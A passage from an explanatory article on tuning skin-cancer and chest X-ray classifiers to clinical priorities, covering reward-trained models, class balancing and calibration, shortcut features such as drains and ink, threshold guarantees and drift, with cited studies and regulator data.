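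On 1,511 test images, the two models performed as follows.

| Measure | Classifier | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma sensitivity | 61.4% | 79.5% |
| Basal cell carcinoma sensitivity | 79.6% | 87.1% |
| Average accuracy | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| Images misclassified | 298 | 333 |

The test set contained 171 melanomas, so the reward-trained model found about 31 more. The classifier had labeled most of them as moles. The classifier's loss already included class weights, but these depended only on how rare each diagnosis was.

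Despite the improvement, the reward-trained model misclassified 35 more images overall. Its average accuracy still rose, probably because that average weights all seven diagnoses equally.

The reward-trained model also spread its probabilities more evenly over the diagnoses. Median entropy, a measure of this spread, rose from 0.30 to 1.46 bits. Barata and colleagues interpret the change as less overconfidence, because entropy was also higher for the cases the models got wrong. But entropy does not measure calibration, and a reward-trained model's outputs need not be probabilities. A clinic that wants to show patients their risk should take it from the original classifier, after recalibration.

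When the researchers modified the reward table, the results changed little or got worse, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to the experts' particular values. This is reassuring for a clinic that is unsure about its reward values. But if the table expresses preferences, a substantially different table should produce a substantially different model.

### Effect on dermatologists' decisions

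Barata and colleagues then tested whether the models helped 89 dermatologists, who completed 613 online tests of ten images each. For every image, the dermatologists first gave a diagnosis and chose whether to dismiss, monitor, treat locally or excise. They answered again after seeing the probabilities from one of the two models.

| Measure | Without AI | With the classifier | With the reward-trained model |
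|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanoma sensitivity | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Optimal management, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Optimal management, melanoma | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

The table was meant to improve results for melanoma, and the gain there is large. For management of all lesions, the advantage over the ordinary classifier is only 3.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (58.0–65.3% and 61.7–68.9%). Part of the improvement over unaided decisions may come from dermatologists seeing the same image twice, although that cannot explain a difference between the two models. Two of every ten images showed melanomas, far more than in most clinics, so the test is a poor guide to how many extra harmless lesions dermatologists would remove in practice.

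### Rewards against thresholds

A reward table takes much more work than a threshold, so it should lead to better decisions. Barata and colleagues compared the two in three management scenarios, using reward tables and thresholds from each of ten experts. They had asked twelve, but two gave incomplete answers. The baseline was a naive model that acted on the classifier's top diagnosis.

The simplest scenario had two groups, malignant and benign, and two actions, excising and dismissing. The naive model excised 68.4% of melanomas. The average was 85.4% with the experts' thresholds and 82.5% with their rewards, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.11). The experts disagreed considerably, and their disagreement affected the results more through thresholds (95% interval 74.7% to 96.0%) than through rewards (75.7% to 89.3%). The averages don't show how much a patient's chance of having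 a melanoma removed would depend on which expert set the values.

The next scenario used all seven diagnoses and added local treatment. Thresholds did better than the reward table, even though a table should be most useful for this kind of problem. Of 307 malignant or precancerous lesions, the naive model mismanaged 21.8% (about 67), the reward-trained model 13.4% (about 41) and the threshold model 5.2% (about 16).

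The threshold model applied its cut-offs in a fixed order, first to the probability of melanoma, then to the overall probability of malignancy, and then to the probabilities of basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. Giving melanoma priority in this way may explain part of the model's success. The comparison also leaves out harmless lesions, so it favours a model that treats more lesions of every kind.

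The researchers combined the experts' tables by taking the median of the ten values for each entry, which may have hurt the reward-trained model. Multiplying a whole table by ten doesn't change any decision, so two experts with identical preferences can write very different numbers unless they agree on a scale first. A table of medians can also express a combination of priorities that none of the ten experts holds. A clinic combining several tables should fix the unit in advance, for example one unneeded biopsy, and have the people who supplied the values check the decisions that follow from the combined table.

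### Monitoring patients with many moles

In the last scenario, the models had to manage 7,375 lesions from 524 high-risk patients. Only 55 were melanomas, all in situ or less than 0.8 mm deep. The models could choose to dismiss, monitor or excise each lesion. Experts set only a moderate penalty for monitoring these melanomas, because most melanomas that doctors find during monitoring grow slowly.

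| Model | Melanomas excised (of 55) | Patients with more than three benign lesions excised (of 524) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5 | 2 |
| Median expert threshold | 14 | 13 |
| Lowest expert threshold | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained | 34 | 23 |

The two threshold rows again show how much the experts differ. With the most cautious expert's threshold instead of the median, 13 more melanomas are found, but 85 more patients have more than three harmless lesions removed. The reward-trained model did better than both thresholds, excising more melanomas than the most cautious one while sparing most of these patients the extra removals.

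It achieved this by monitoring many lesions. It would have monitored 11 more melanomas and dismissed the remaining 10. It would also have monitored 3,045 of the benign lesions (41.6%), or nearly six per patient. Barata and colleagues consider this similar to how expert clinicians look after high-risk patients, but a clinic would need enough appointments, and the results assume that monitoring catches the melanomas in time.

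Other differences between the models could also explain the better result. The researchers let this version compare each lesion with the patient's others, by dividing the lesion's description by the patient's average, and rewarded it for the total over all of a patient's lesions. They also trained and tested it on different parts of this patient group, but had trained the original classifier on other images. A fairer test would give a threshold model the same comparison between lesions and the same training data.

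A middle option also makes sense without reinforcement learning. In *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, an interview study about skin cancer detection in primary care, patients, clinicians and developers discussed how hard it is to set a single threshold between benign and malignant. Several suggested three levels, with further assessment for lesions near the threshold. Adding the third level requires only a second threshold.

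### Later reward designs

Barata and colleagues name two limitations of their method. A developer has to retrain the model whenever the rewards change, while a clinic can change a threshold immediately. The tables also contain only doctors' preferences, although *Reinforced Learning Model Can Improve Sensitivity of Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Gotkine, 2023), a news report, described the method as taking patients' preferences into account too. The researchers propose that doctors and patients write tables together in the future.

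No replication with a new group of experts seems to have been published. The closest follow-up is *gPSRM* (2024), which applied Q-learning to skin images from the same public challenge and derived the rewards from data. It reports that accuracy rose from 88.2% to 91.4% for one model and from 87.9% to 92.8% for another, but accuracy does not measure whether a model follows anyone's priorities.

Reinforcement learning does not by itself build in a clinical priority. In *A novel multi-agent spatiotemporal fusion framework for intelligent skin cancer diagnosis*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) reward their system with +1 for any correct diagnosis and −1 for any wrong one, so a missed melanoma counts the same as a false alarm. The expected reward of a diagnosis with probability p is 2p − 1, so the most probable diagnosis always has the highest expected reward. The reported performance is hard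 to interpret, because one table gives the full model an AUC of 0.510 and another gives it 0.955 on the same dataset.

Developers of models that answer in words make similar choices. Often the model writes several answers to one question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. *Skin-R1* (2025) includes a separate reward for telling malignant from benign lesions, which is closer to a clinician's priority. *DermoGPT* (2026) gives partial credit for diagnoses that are close to the right one in a classification of diseases. If the classification groups diseases by cell type, melanoma is close to mole, so calling a melanoma a mole, the most dangerous mistake, could earn partial credit. *EchoSonar-R* (2026), a model for heart ultrasound, penalises missed and invented findings equally. In *MedUPS* (2026), correctness counts three times as much as completeness, but the developers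 chose these weights in advance and did not test others.

Even a carefully weighted reward depends on the labels used to compute it. *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (2025) reports that reward training on chest X-rays raised a model's average F1 from 0.282 to 0.346 on the dataset that supplied its training labels. Results on other datasets suggested that the model had mainly adapted to the training dataset's labelling convention.

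A developer without access to clinicians might have a language model write the table, but in a clinic the result would look complete and well argued even though no clinician or patient had agreed to it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) used ChatGPT to write both the values and their clinical justification for a medical experiment. The researchers needed only a plausible table to demonstrate a method, and they say real use would require one that reflects the interests of everyone involved.

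No published work appears to include a reward table for skin cancer written by patients. *Patients' and dermatologists' preferences in artificial intelligence–driven skin cancer diagnostics* surveyed both groups about what would make them accept an AI system, not about how bad they consider each mistake.

In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) propose combining the views of a community and its physicians in one prediction, using a single learned weight. They tested this only in simulations, where the weight moved towards physicians when the community's feedback became noisier, and towards the community when the physicians' feedback became more biased. That makes sense if both groups are estimating the same fact. But if patients mind a scar less than their doctors assume, neither group is wrong, and the weight has no error to correct.

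## Choosing and balancing the training examples

Developers can also give melanoma priority by changing which images the model learns from and how often it sees them. If the invented clinic trains a model on its 10,000 lesions, the model sees 49 harmless lesions for every melanoma. Many developers even this out before training, usually in one of four ways:

- Random undersampling discards harmless lesions until both classes are the same size. The clinic would keep 200 melanomas and 200 harmless lesions and lose 9,600 images.
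- Random oversampling draws melanomas repeatedly until there are 9,800 of them. Each melanoma then appears 49 times on average.
- Synthetic examples make up the difference with artificial melanomas. The best-known method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), takes a melanoma and one of its nearest neighbours among the other melanomas, and creates a new example at a random point between them.
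- Balanced batches keep every image but fill each training batch with equal numbers, such as 16 melanomas and 16 harmless lesions. Over a whole training run, this is close to oversampling.

SMOTE suits tables of measurements, such as age and tumour diameter. Interpolating between two photographs superimposes them, so developers of image models have to interpolate between the network's internal representations or generate new images another way.

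### From a balanced score to a true probability

Suppose 50 lesions in the clinic look alike and one is a melanoma, so each has a 2% probability of melanoma. After oversampling, the melanoma appears about 49 times in the training data, alongside the 49 harmless lesions, and the model learns to give them all a score of 0.5. Undersampling leads to the same score by removing 48 of the 49 harmless lesions. Both methods multiply the predicted odds of melanoma by 49, as a class weight of 49 on melanoma would.

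The developer can recover the true probability by dividing the odds by the same factor. If q is the share of melanomas in training and π is the prevalence in the clinic, a score s corresponds to a probability p where

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × [π / (1 − π)] / [q / (1 − q)]

When s and q are both 0.5 and π is 0.02, the right-hand side is 1/49, so p is 1/50, or 2%. The next table applies the formula to other scores from a model whose training set was half melanomas.

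| Score | True probability at 2% prevalence | True probability at 12% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.33 | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| 0.50 | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.90 | 15.5% | 55.1% |
| 0.99 | 66.9% | 93.1% |

The clinic's 1% threshold therefore corresponds to a score of 0.33. If the developer applies the 1% threshold to uncorrected scores, or combines balanced batches with a class weight, melanoma gets extra weight twice.

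Like logit adjustment, the formula assumes that each class looks the same in training as in the clinic and that only the proportions differ. This is true when the developer resamples the clinic's own images at random. It is doubtful when the melanomas come from a specialist archive and the moles from elsewhere. It is also doubtful when prevalence is higher because another doctor has already picked out the suspicious lesions, since the harmless ones among them will look more like melanoma than usual. In these cases, the developer should recalibrate the model on images from the clinic.

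*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues) used simulations and records from the International Stroke Trial to test a correction for models trained on balanced data. The corrected models were generally better calibrated than the uncorrected ones, and ranked patients equally well.

### What balancing does to calibration and ranking

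Since the distortion is predictable, balancing could still be worthwhile if it helped models to rank patients. Three studies tested this. The first, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022), used logistic regression to predict cancer in 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, 20% of whom had cancer. It compared models fitted to the original data with models fitted to data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE. AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case.

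At a threshold of 50%, the standard model trained on the original data found only 31% of cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Models trained on balanced data had sensitivities of about 70% to 75% and specificities in the mid-70s. The researchers got similar results without balancing the data by lowering the original model's threshold to 19%, the share of cancers in the training data.

They also simulated 24 scenarios, 2,000 times each. The median AUC without balancing was never lower than with it. Undersampling often reduced AUC, because it discards data. In one scenario it left about 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without, too few for standard logistic regression with 24 predictors.

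The researchers measured miscalibration by the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every predicted log odds to make the predictions right on average. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk. The correction formula predicts an intercept of −log((1 − π) / π) after balancing, and the simulated intercepts were close to this value.

| Share of patients with the outcome | Intercept expected from the formula | Median intercept after balancing |
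|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Most of this damage is therefore reversible. When the researchers re-estimated the intercept, the medians returned to nearly zero, except in the scenario with too few patients. However, oversampling and SMOTE also made predictions too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Re-estimating the intercept does not correct this because it shifts all the predictions by the same amount.

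Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the simulations to more flexible methods. They generated 2,000 datasets for each of 18 scenarios and compared 30 combinations of balancing method and algorithm. In a third of the scenarios, 2% of patients had the outcome, as in the invented clinic. The next table shows median AUCs from one of these 2% scenarios, with about 1,800 patients in the training data.

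| Algorithm | No balancing | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Balancing helped two of the algorithms. The support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between the classes, improved most, but its best result only matched logistic regression without balancing. XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, got worse with every balancing method.

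Every form of balancing led models to overestimate risk at 2% prevalence. Recalibration did not always correct this, but Carriero and colleagues re-estimated only the intercept. A method that also stretches or compresses the predictions might have corrected more of the error.

Real patient data gave similar results. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical prediction tasks, using records from 605,842 patients. Balancing lowered AUC by a median of 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. For undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of participants had, oversampling left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162.

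In one task, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. With so much data, discarding most of the common class loses little information. But the Brier score still worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19.

### When balancing can help image models

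None of these studies used images. An image network has to learn its own features from small batches, so balancing might help it in ways that do not apply to logistic regression. Balancing ensures that every batch contains melanomas, which many random batches do not. Developers can also rotate, crop and recolour each copy of a melanoma, so that oversampling does not repeat the same picture 49 times.

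Undersampling may have a more lasting effect than a class weight, as it did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments with cats and dogs. Oversampling repeats melanomas, which is close to weighting them, so its effect may fade too.

Balancing can also make better use of limited training time. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the coding agent had 40 minutes per run to train a model that marks fractures on children's wrist X-rays. After the model raised many false alarms, the agent rebuilt the training set with two fracture-free images for every image with a fracture, and performance on the validation set improved. The example shows that the best mixture depends on which errors a model makes and need not be half and half. But it is weak evidence for balancing, because the agent judged the change on the same images it used for all its other choices.

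The natural mixture is the sensible default for the invented clinic. Its developers could train a second candidate with 8 melanomas in each batch of 32, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 16, compared with 49 for an even split. Andersen and colleagues suggest that milder ratios like this might distort probabilities less, but did not test them. After correcting both candidates for prevalence, the developers can compare their net benefit at r = 99. Repeating images, like changing a weight or a threshold, cannot make up for a lack of nail melanomas.

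### Requests about what the model should ignore

Clinicians may also care about how a model reaches its answer. A pneumothorax is air around the lung that makes it collapse, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. A model trained to detect pneumothorax can learn to recognise the drain instead. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the disease. A model that relies on it can score well on a test set but miss patients who have not been treated yet, and raise false alarms for patients who still have a drain after their lung has recovered.

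Clinicians may ask that a model not rely on chest drains. Class weights and thresholds cannot meet this request, because they treat all images with the same diagnosis alike. The developer has to know which images show a drain, and then change the training so that drains no longer help the model predict the diagnosis.

Zhao and colleagues gave their coding agent such a request. In the April 2026 version of the study, the agent worked with SIIM-ACR, a public set of chest X-rays that has no labels for drains. The researchers therefore trained a drain detector on other X-rays that had drain labels, and used its predictions as labels for every SIIM-ACR image. On its own test images, the detector found every drain and had a specificity of 95.2%.

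These labels showed that drains were a useful shortcut. Among the training images, 59.9% of those with a pneumothorax had a predicted drain, compared with 10.2% of those without. A predicted drain therefore multiplied the odds of pneumothorax by almost 6. A classifier that used only the drain had an AUC of 0.746 on the test set.

The agent first changed the sampling. It divided the images into four groups (pneumothorax with and without a drain, and no pneumothorax with and without a drain) and filled the training batches equally from all four. In these batches, half of the images in each class show a drain, so the drain does not help predict the disease.

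Group balancing also changes how common the disease is in the training data, so the model's scores need to be corrected for prevalence. *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies* examines this problem in a classifier trained on four groups of equal size and then applied to a population where the groups differ in size.

The agent then added gradient reversal. The network's main part, the backbone, turned each X-ray into a set of features. One output used these features to predict pneumothorax, and a second used them to predict the drain. Training improved the drain output as usual, but reversed the signal that it sent back to the backbone. The backbone therefore learned to reduce

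loss for pneumothorax − λ × loss for drain

so it favoured features that revealed the disease but not the drain. The setting λ controls how strongly the network avoids information about drains. The agent chose 0.3, because 0.1 had little effect and higher values made training unstable. Group balancing probably made this step easier. If drains and disease usually occur together in the training batches, a network can hardly hide one without losing information about the other.

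Finally, the agent used mixup and label smoothing to discourage overconfident predictions. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in random proportions. Label smoothing moves the target labels slightly away from 0 and 1. Both can change the predicted probabilities, which is another reason to recalibrate the finished model.

### How far the model stopped relying on drains

The researchers compared the resulting model with a baseline trained without these steps. Their main metric was the partial correlation between the predicted probabilities of pneumothorax and of a drain, controlling for the true diagnosis. They controlled for the diagnosis because even a perfect model gives higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains if drains and pneumothorax occur together. They also measured the share of false positives that came from images with a predicted drain.

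A later version of the study repeated the experiment on NIH ChestX-ray14, a larger public collection, using a drain detector with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy.

| Measure | April 2026 version, SIIM-ACR | Later version, NIH ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation with the drain | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.53 → 0.07 |
| Share of false positives with a drain | 60% → 31% | 40% → 19% |

The remaining dependence was much smaller in the later version, but the two versions used different images, so the difference may not come from a better method. The later version also tested the model on five external collections with about 210,000 images in total, including X-rays from Aachen and Nagoya.

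The share of false positives with a drain can also fall because false alarms become more common in patients without one. But in the April version, the median score of pneumothorax-free images with a drain fell from 0.55 to 0.38, which suggests a real improvement. Only about 10% of pneumothorax-free images show a drain, so the shares imply that a patient without a pneumothorax was about 13 times as likely to cause a false alarm if they had a drain, and still about 4 times as likely after the changes.

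Errors in the drain labels could matter more than the detector's high accuracy suggests. In the April version, the detector wrongly reported a drain in 4.8% of drain-free test images. If it did so equally often in SIIM-ACR, more than four in ten of the pneumothorax-free images labelled as having a drain had none. Shortcut errors show up most clearly in this group. The researchers also used the same predicted labels for training and evaluation, so the results would not reveal reliance on a kind of drain that the detector missed.

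The agent selected models by AUC, which may have worked against the request. If drains predict disease in the validation images as well, a model can raise its AUC by relying on them. A developer could avoid this by calculating AUC separately for images with and without a drain, and selecting models by the lower of the two.

The clinician had also named the shortcut in advance, so the experiment does not establish whether the agent could find an unknown one, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Many shortcuts come from differences between hospitals, scanners or labelling habits, which a clinician is less likely to notice than a tube.

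### Ink markings and rulers

Photographs of skin lesions can contain similar shortcuts. Doctors may draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion before removing it, or place a ruler next to a lesion they want to measure. If they do this more often for melanomas than for moles, a model can learn to treat ink or a ruler as a sign of melanoma.

Suppose ink appears in 60 of the invented clinic's 200 melanoma images (30%) and 490 of its 9,800 harmless ones (5%). The developer could balance the four groups as the agent did, but the model would then see each inked melanoma about 42 times in every 10,000 draws and might memorise it. A gentler option is to sample the melanomas so that 5% of those drawn have ink, the same share as among the harmless lesions.

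| Group | Images | Draws per image with equal groups | Draws per image with matched ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ink | 60 | 41.7 | 0.2 |
| Melanoma without ink | 140 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Harmless with ink | 490 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Harmless without ink | 9,310 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Matching removes the link between ink and melanoma but keeps melanomas at 2% of the draws, so the scores need no correction for prevalence. Its weakness is that inked melanomas are rare among the draws.

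A model that ignores ink may underestimate the risk of inked lesions, because 11% of the inked lesions in this dataset are melanomas. The clinic should accept this if it wants an independent opinion, since the ink only shows that a doctor was already suspicious.

Rulers need slightly different treatment because they also show a lesion's size, which can be a sign of melanoma. Cropping rulers out of the photographs removes the scale, but the clinic can record the diameter and give it to the model as a separate input. The specification could include both requests in a sampling plan.

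| Item | Ink markings | Rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician request | "Do not rely on pen marks." | "Do not treat a ruler as a warning sign." |
| Labels | Staff record whether each image shows ink. If software does this, they check a sample from all four groups. | Staff record whether each image shows a ruler, and note the lesion's diameter. |
| Sampling | The same share of inked images among melanomas and harmless lesions. | The same share of images with rulers among melanomas and harmless lesions, within each size range. |
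| New photographs | Taken before anyone marks the skin. | Taken once with a ruler and once without. |
| Validation | Sensitivity and specificity with and without ink. | Sensitivity and specificity with and without a ruler. |

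## Setting the threshold and showing what it delivers

A trained model gives each lesion a score, and the developer has to choose the score at which the clinic does a biopsy. The invented clinic's harm ratio of 99 means a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma is above 1%, but that threshold only works if the model's probabilities are right. The clinic also wants evidence that the finished model finds at least 95% of melanomas.

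### From scores to a frozen threshold

The developer can proceed in four steps:

1. Check on the validation set whether the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, and recalibrate if they don't.
2. Choose the threshold on validation data, by the harm ratio or by the sensitivity floor.
3. Freeze the threshold, along with everything else that affects the decision.
4. Apply the frozen model to the test set once and report the result.

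Calibration matters most near the threshold. A plot of all probabilities from 0 to 1 squeezes the region around 1% into a corner, so the developer should examine it separately. If 2,000 validation lesions have an average predicted probability of 1%, about 20 of them should be melanomas. If 40 are, the model underestimates the risk by half, and the clinic's 1% threshold corresponds to an actual risk of 2%. A count of 25 would be weak evidence of miscalibration, because chance typically moves such a count by four or five. To recalibrate, developers often fit a logistic regression with the model's log odds as its only input, which shifts all the predictions and stretches or compresses them.

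With a harm ratio, the decision rule gives the threshold directly. A developer who distrusts the model's probabilities can instead calculate the total harm at every threshold on the validation set and choose the one with the least harm. With a sensitivity floor of 95%, the developer sorts the validation melanomas by score and picks the highest threshold that still flags 95% of them. If there are 200 melanomas, that threshold is the 11th-lowest score. The invented clinic has both a harm ratio and a sensitivity floor, so its developer starts with a threshold of 1% and checks that it flags at least 190 of the 200 melanomas and no more than 32% of all lesions.

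Freezing has to include the image processing, the rule for combining several photographs, and the treatment of photographs the software cannot read. MelaFind, a camera system for dermatologists, shows why unreadable images matter. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2011), the US regulator's account of the evidence, reports that MelaFind gave no reading for 155 of 1,794 lesions. Of these, 29 (18.7%) were melanomas or other high-grade lesions, compared with 11.7% of the lesions MelaFind flagged. If doctors had left the unreadable lesions alone, sensitivity for these diagnoses would have been 84% instead of 98%. The instructions therefore tell dermatologists to consider a biopsy when the device gives no reading.

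If the model fails on the test set and the developer then lowers the threshold, the test images have become validation images, and only new images can confirm the result. Regulators may also want to review the change. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) lists a new cut-off value among the changes to skin cancer devices that would likely need a new submission, unless the agency has already cleared a plan for the change.

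### How many melanomas a claim needs

Suppose the model finds 95 of 100 melanomas in the test set. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 89% to 98%, so the model would fail the clinic's specification, which requires the lower end to be at least 90%. Finding 190 of 200 gives the same sensitivity but an interval of 91% to 97%, so the model would pass.

A model that finds all 100 melanomas in a test set could plausibly miss about 3 in 100 future melanomas. If its true miss rate is q, the chance of finding all 100 is (1 − q)^100, which is still 4.8% when q is 3%. For a developer to claim a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the model must find every melanoma in a test set of at least 299, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99^n is below 0.05. In a clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, collecting that many takes about 15,000 lesions. If the model misses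 one, the developer needs 473 melanomas.

| Misses in the test set | Melanomas needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The model's true sensitivity also has to be above the 95% floor for it to pass reliably. At exactly 95%, the model has only a 58% chance of finding at least 190 of 200 melanomas. At 97%, the chance is about 96%.

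The prospective PROVE-AI study shows how much the wording of the target matters. It tested ADAE, an open-source algorithm, at a threshold that had given 95% sensitivity on images from the 2020 ISIC challenge. *Reporting Summary* (Rotemberg, 2023) explains that the researchers accepted a margin of 5 percentage points and calculated that 86 melanomas would give them an 80% chance of showing a sensitivity above 90% if the true value was 95%. The study could therefore succeed without proving that ADAE finds 95% of melanomas.

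MelaFind's maker set a harder target, a sensitivity of at least 95% at 95% confidence. It planned for at least 93 melanomas, the smallest number that could support that claim with one miss. In the main analysis, the device found 112 of 114. By the exact calculation in the table, two misses would have required 124 melanomas. The maker used a more lenient method, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, and got a lower bound of 95.1%. With a third miss, the device would have fallen short of the target even by this method. FDA calculated lower limits of 95.0% for a 90% interval and 94.1% for a 95% interval, and accepted that the device had met the target.

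### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that flags exactly 190 of 200 validation melanomas has a 58% chance of missing more than 5% of future ones. The Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm and conformal risk control both correct for this, but with different guarantees.

Neyman and Pearson were statisticians who proposed limiting one type of error and then making the other as rare as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) turned this idea into an algorithm that works with any model that produces scores. The developer chooses the highest acceptable miss rate, α, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. The steps are:

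1. Set some melanomas aside and train the model on the rest, together with all the harmless lesions. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) describes the same division of the data for classifying text.
2. Score the n melanomas set aside and sort them from lowest to highest.
3. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, calculate v(k), the chance that a threshold missing k of these melanomas has a true miss rate above α.
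4. Take the largest k for which v(k) is no more than δ, and flag every lesion that scores at least as high as melanoma k + 1 in the sorted list.

In these terms, the formula given by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, is

v(k) = sum from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j melanomas from n. With 200 melanomas and both limits at 5%, v(4) is 2.6% and v(5) is 6.2%. The threshold may therefore miss four, and it sits at the fifth-lowest score. With fewer than 59 melanomas, even v(0) exceeds 5%, and the algorithm has no threshold to offer. The version that Liu and colleagues present sets both limits to 10% by default. That takes only 22 melanomas, but a developer who keeps the default has agreed to miss up to one melanoma in ten.

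Conformal risk control limits an average instead. The developer defines a loss for each case, such as 1 for a missed melanoma and 0 for one that the model finds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) states the rule for a set of n cases whose loss can never exceed B:

n / (n + 1) × average loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The developer calculates the average loss on melanomas not used in training and chooses the highest threshold that satisfies the rule. The term B / (n + 1) counts the next melanoma as a miss. When the loss only counts misses, the rule becomes (misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, so a 5% limit can be met with as few as 19 melanomas, and 200 melanomas allow nine misses.

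The next table compares the methods for 200 melanomas and a 5% limit. Its averages and chances describe the results we would see if many developers each drew their own 200 melanomas.

| Method | Misses allowed among the 200 | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 95%, no correction | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
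| Neyman-Pearson | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

A clinic sets its threshold once and keeps using it, so a guarantee that holds only on average across many hypothetical clinics gives it little assurance. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee suits a sensitivity floor better, although its lower threshold will lead to more unnecessary biopsies.

Conformal risk control allows a wider range of losses. For example, a missed invasive melanoma could count as 1 and a missed melanoma in situ as 0.3. However, the loss must never rise as the threshold falls. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition, the actual average loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. The clinic's total harm breaks the condition, because a lower threshold removes misses but adds biopsies. Replacing each lesion's loss with the largest loss it would have at that threshold or any lower one restores the condition, but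 it doesn't help with total harm. Every harmless lesion gets a biopsy at the lowest threshold, so its replacement loss is 1 at every threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee can hold without the condition if the choice of threshold is stable, meaning roughly that one additional case has little effect on it. A developer would have to establish that stability separately.

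Both guarantees depend on future melanomas resembling those used to set the threshold. Ten photographs of one tumour do not count as ten melanomas. The guarantees also apply to melanomas as a whole, so if 4% of the clinic's melanomas grow under a nail, the model could miss all of them and still stay within a 5% limit on missed melanomas.

### How a frozen threshold drifts

A threshold based on a sensitivity floor depends only on the scores of melanomas, so it keeps its sensitivity when prevalence changes, as long as melanomas look the same. A threshold based on a harm ratio stops matching the chosen ratio. If prevalence in the invented clinic rises from 2% to 12%, a lesion at the 1% threshold has a true probability of about 6%, and the threshold corresponds to a harm ratio of 15 instead of 99. If prevalence falls to 0.5%, it corresponds to a ratio of about 400. The developer can correct the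 probabilities for the new prevalence, but only after someone notices the change.

A new camera can change the model's scores. If its images halve the odds the model gives every lesion, only lesions that used to score about 2% or more will reach the 1% threshold. The clinic would be slow to notice this from missed melanomas, because it sees only about 17 melanomas a month if it photographs 10,000 lesions a year. It would notice sooner from the share of lesions flagged, which is 31% at point B. A fall to 25% would stand out within a month.

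The clearest published example of drift comes from DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a lesion and analyses what comes back. Its specificity varied with who selected the lesions. The threshold gave nearly the same results on similar lesions. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, a copy of FDA's decision summary, gives a sensitivity of 96.5% for three types of skin cancer on the data used for tuning, with a specificity of 20.6% on lesions that doctors had biopsied. In the main study of 1,579 lesions, the figures were 95.5% and 20.7%. But on tuning lesions that doctors had selected and not biopsied, specificity was 33.0%. The maker, DermaSensor (2026), reports that the device cleared 61% to 77% of harmless lesions that had looked suspicious to patients. Lesions that worry only the patient are probably easier to recognise as harmless, so specificity measured in one group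 poorly predicts specificity in the other.

ADAE's specificity also differs between studies. It was 37.4% in PROVE-AI. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) tested the same algorithm on suspicious lesions from several centres and measured 67.3%. In that study, ADAE found more melanomas than the dermatologists, who had a sensitivity of 73.4% and a specificity of 82.8%. A different cut-off, rather than drift alone, could explain part of the gap between the studies. Still, a hospital that planned its biopsy list around either study's specificity for ADAE could be badly wrong.

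### Operating points of real melanoma tools

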